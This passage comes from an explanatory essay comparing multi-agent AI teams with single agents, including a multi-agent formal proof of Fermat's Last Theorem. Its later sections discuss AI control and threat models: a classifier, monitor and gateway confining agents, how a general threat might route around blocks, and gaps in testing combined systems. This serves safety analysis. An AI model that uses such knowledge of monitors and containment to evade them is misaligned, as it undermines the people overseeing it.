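where I(Y; C) is how much C reveals about Y. An agent that makes perfect use of C therefore does at least as well as a team that relies on the messages. Real models often make poor use of long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when that happens.

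The inequality also assumes that a single agent can take in all of C. The detergent company's coordinator can't see the photo, so even a crude list of active wells gives it new information. Calling a specialist can therefore be worthwhile even if the message loses most of the detail. If a model could have read everything itself, dividing the work among copies of it needs another justification, such as speed.

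Longer messages preserve more information but use more of the budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) estimates that an m-token message uses 2m tokens, because one agent has to write it and another has to read it.

### When does a team beat one agent?

The broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 study from Google and MIT by Kim, Gu and colleagues. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, a relative gain equivalent to raising a score from 40% to 72%. On a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

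Checking greatly reduced errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately, but by a factor of 4.4 in teams with a coordinator that checked the results. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested that rule on simulated customer-service conversations. Teams scored 28 points lower than single agents on average, and they scored lower even in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. However, the models were small or mid-range, and the planning agent never saw the descriptions of the tools it was planning to use. When it ordered a change to a record, another agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. This is a flaw in one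 design, but it shows how much can go wrong when one agent hands work to another.

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team equal budgets of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. Single agents matched or outperformed the teams at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

Newer models don't clearly change this picture. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from the single agent's in only one of the four comparisons. But coordination can become cheaper. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor had old and new versions of its agent swarm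 build the database program SQLite from scratch. The new, better-coordinated version achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

Most of these experiments build each team from copies of one language model. They test whether dividing the work helps, but they provide little evidence on whether parts with different abilities can combine into something broader, which is what Drexler and Tomašev have in mind.

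### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer can check. Over 11 days, dozens of Claude agents wrote it in the programming language Lean, producing 13 million lines of code and about six billion tokens of output. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish next.

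The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph of all the statements to prove and how they depend on one another, so an agent can see what needs doing without remembering the project's history.

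In November, Anthropic repeated the work without Prove2Me or a researcher steering it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, which used ordinary programming tools and a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens used in the first project. If all 1,000 agents worked the whole time, a single agent at the same pace would have needed more than three years. But Anthropic gave the team 47 lemmas (intermediate results) already proved in the first project and a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. People had already done part of the coordinator's job of splitting up the task.

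Formal mathematics suits teams of agents unusually well because one agent can pass work to another with almost no loss of information. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, another agent can use it without knowing how it was proved, and Lean rejects false proofs before they can affect later work. An agent given an enzyme's stability score needs to know how the score was obtained, and an error in it can go undetected.

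The project is strong evidence that a team of agents can do work far too long for one agent. It is weaker evidence that combining agents creates breadth, because every agent ran the same general-purpose model. The agents were also formalising a known proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

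### Are workarounds an illusion of generality?

Hendrycks and colleagues would be wary of calling any such assembly general. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses its strengths to compensate for serious weaknesses, which can create "a brittle illusion of general capability". Their main examples are long contexts and search tools, which commonly substitute for lasting memory. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that last days or weeks, and that search also hides how unreliably models recall what they learned in training.

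The first Fermat attempts support this objection, since the agents' memory failed as the project grew. But in the attempt that eventually succeeded, the workaround held up for 11 days on an enormous project. Harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Companies use files and specialists as workarounds too, and their abilities are still real. Drexler points out that organisations, not individuals, have today's superhuman abilities.

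An assembly may still be brittle when the task changes. A graph of theorems would be little use in a negotiation, which has no agreed list of steps and nothing like Lean to check them. An assembly is most convincing as a general system if it can build a new workaround when the old one stops working. The 1,000 agents did a little of this by organising their own work with general tools, but their problem was already well laid out.

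Even a brittle assembly could be dangerous, though, in the hands of an attacker who can retry cheaply.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

The specialist in the earlier six-stage plan, with a 0.99 chance of success at its best stage, almost never completed the plan alone. Suppose someone connects six such specialists, one for each stage. With perfect handoffs, they complete the plan 94% of the time. If each of the five handoffs has a 10% chance of losing something essential, they still complete it 56% of the time:

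0.99⁶ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.56

The broad system, with a 0.8 chance of success at every stage, succeeded overall 26% of the time. It would do better than the six specialists only if each handoff between them failed more than about 23% of the time. An evaluator who tested the specialists one at a time would find each of them nearly harmless.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is. Testing every combination would be impractical, since the 57 biological tools that RAND rated can form 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three. It makes more sense to test the best available coordinating model with the most capable specialist tools and repeat the test whenever either improves.

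Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Its abilities could build up slowly as people connect more agents, or jump when someone introduces a coordinator that is better at assigning tasks. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents are forming stable, closely connected clusters.

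However, a general threat has to find another route when someone blocks the first. In an assembly of models, the coordinator would normally do that, so it would need broad knowledge even if specialists supplied most of the skills. A general language model coordinated the successful Fermat teams, and general models ran the many agents behind the Hugging Face break-in, so neither case shows that narrow parts alone can form a general threat. The coordinator doesn't have to be multimodal, though, if another model can answer its questions about images well enough. A collection of services also has no goal of its own, so a person or an agent would have to supply one.

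Control is easier when one organisation runs the whole team of agents. In Anthropic's November experiment, each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access and could reach the outside only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit in advance, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. A patchwork of agents spread across many companies would have no such gateway. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, with people approving outputs before they take effect. These measures would remove much of the speed and convenience that make businesses want the agents, so companies may not adopt them unless regulators require it.
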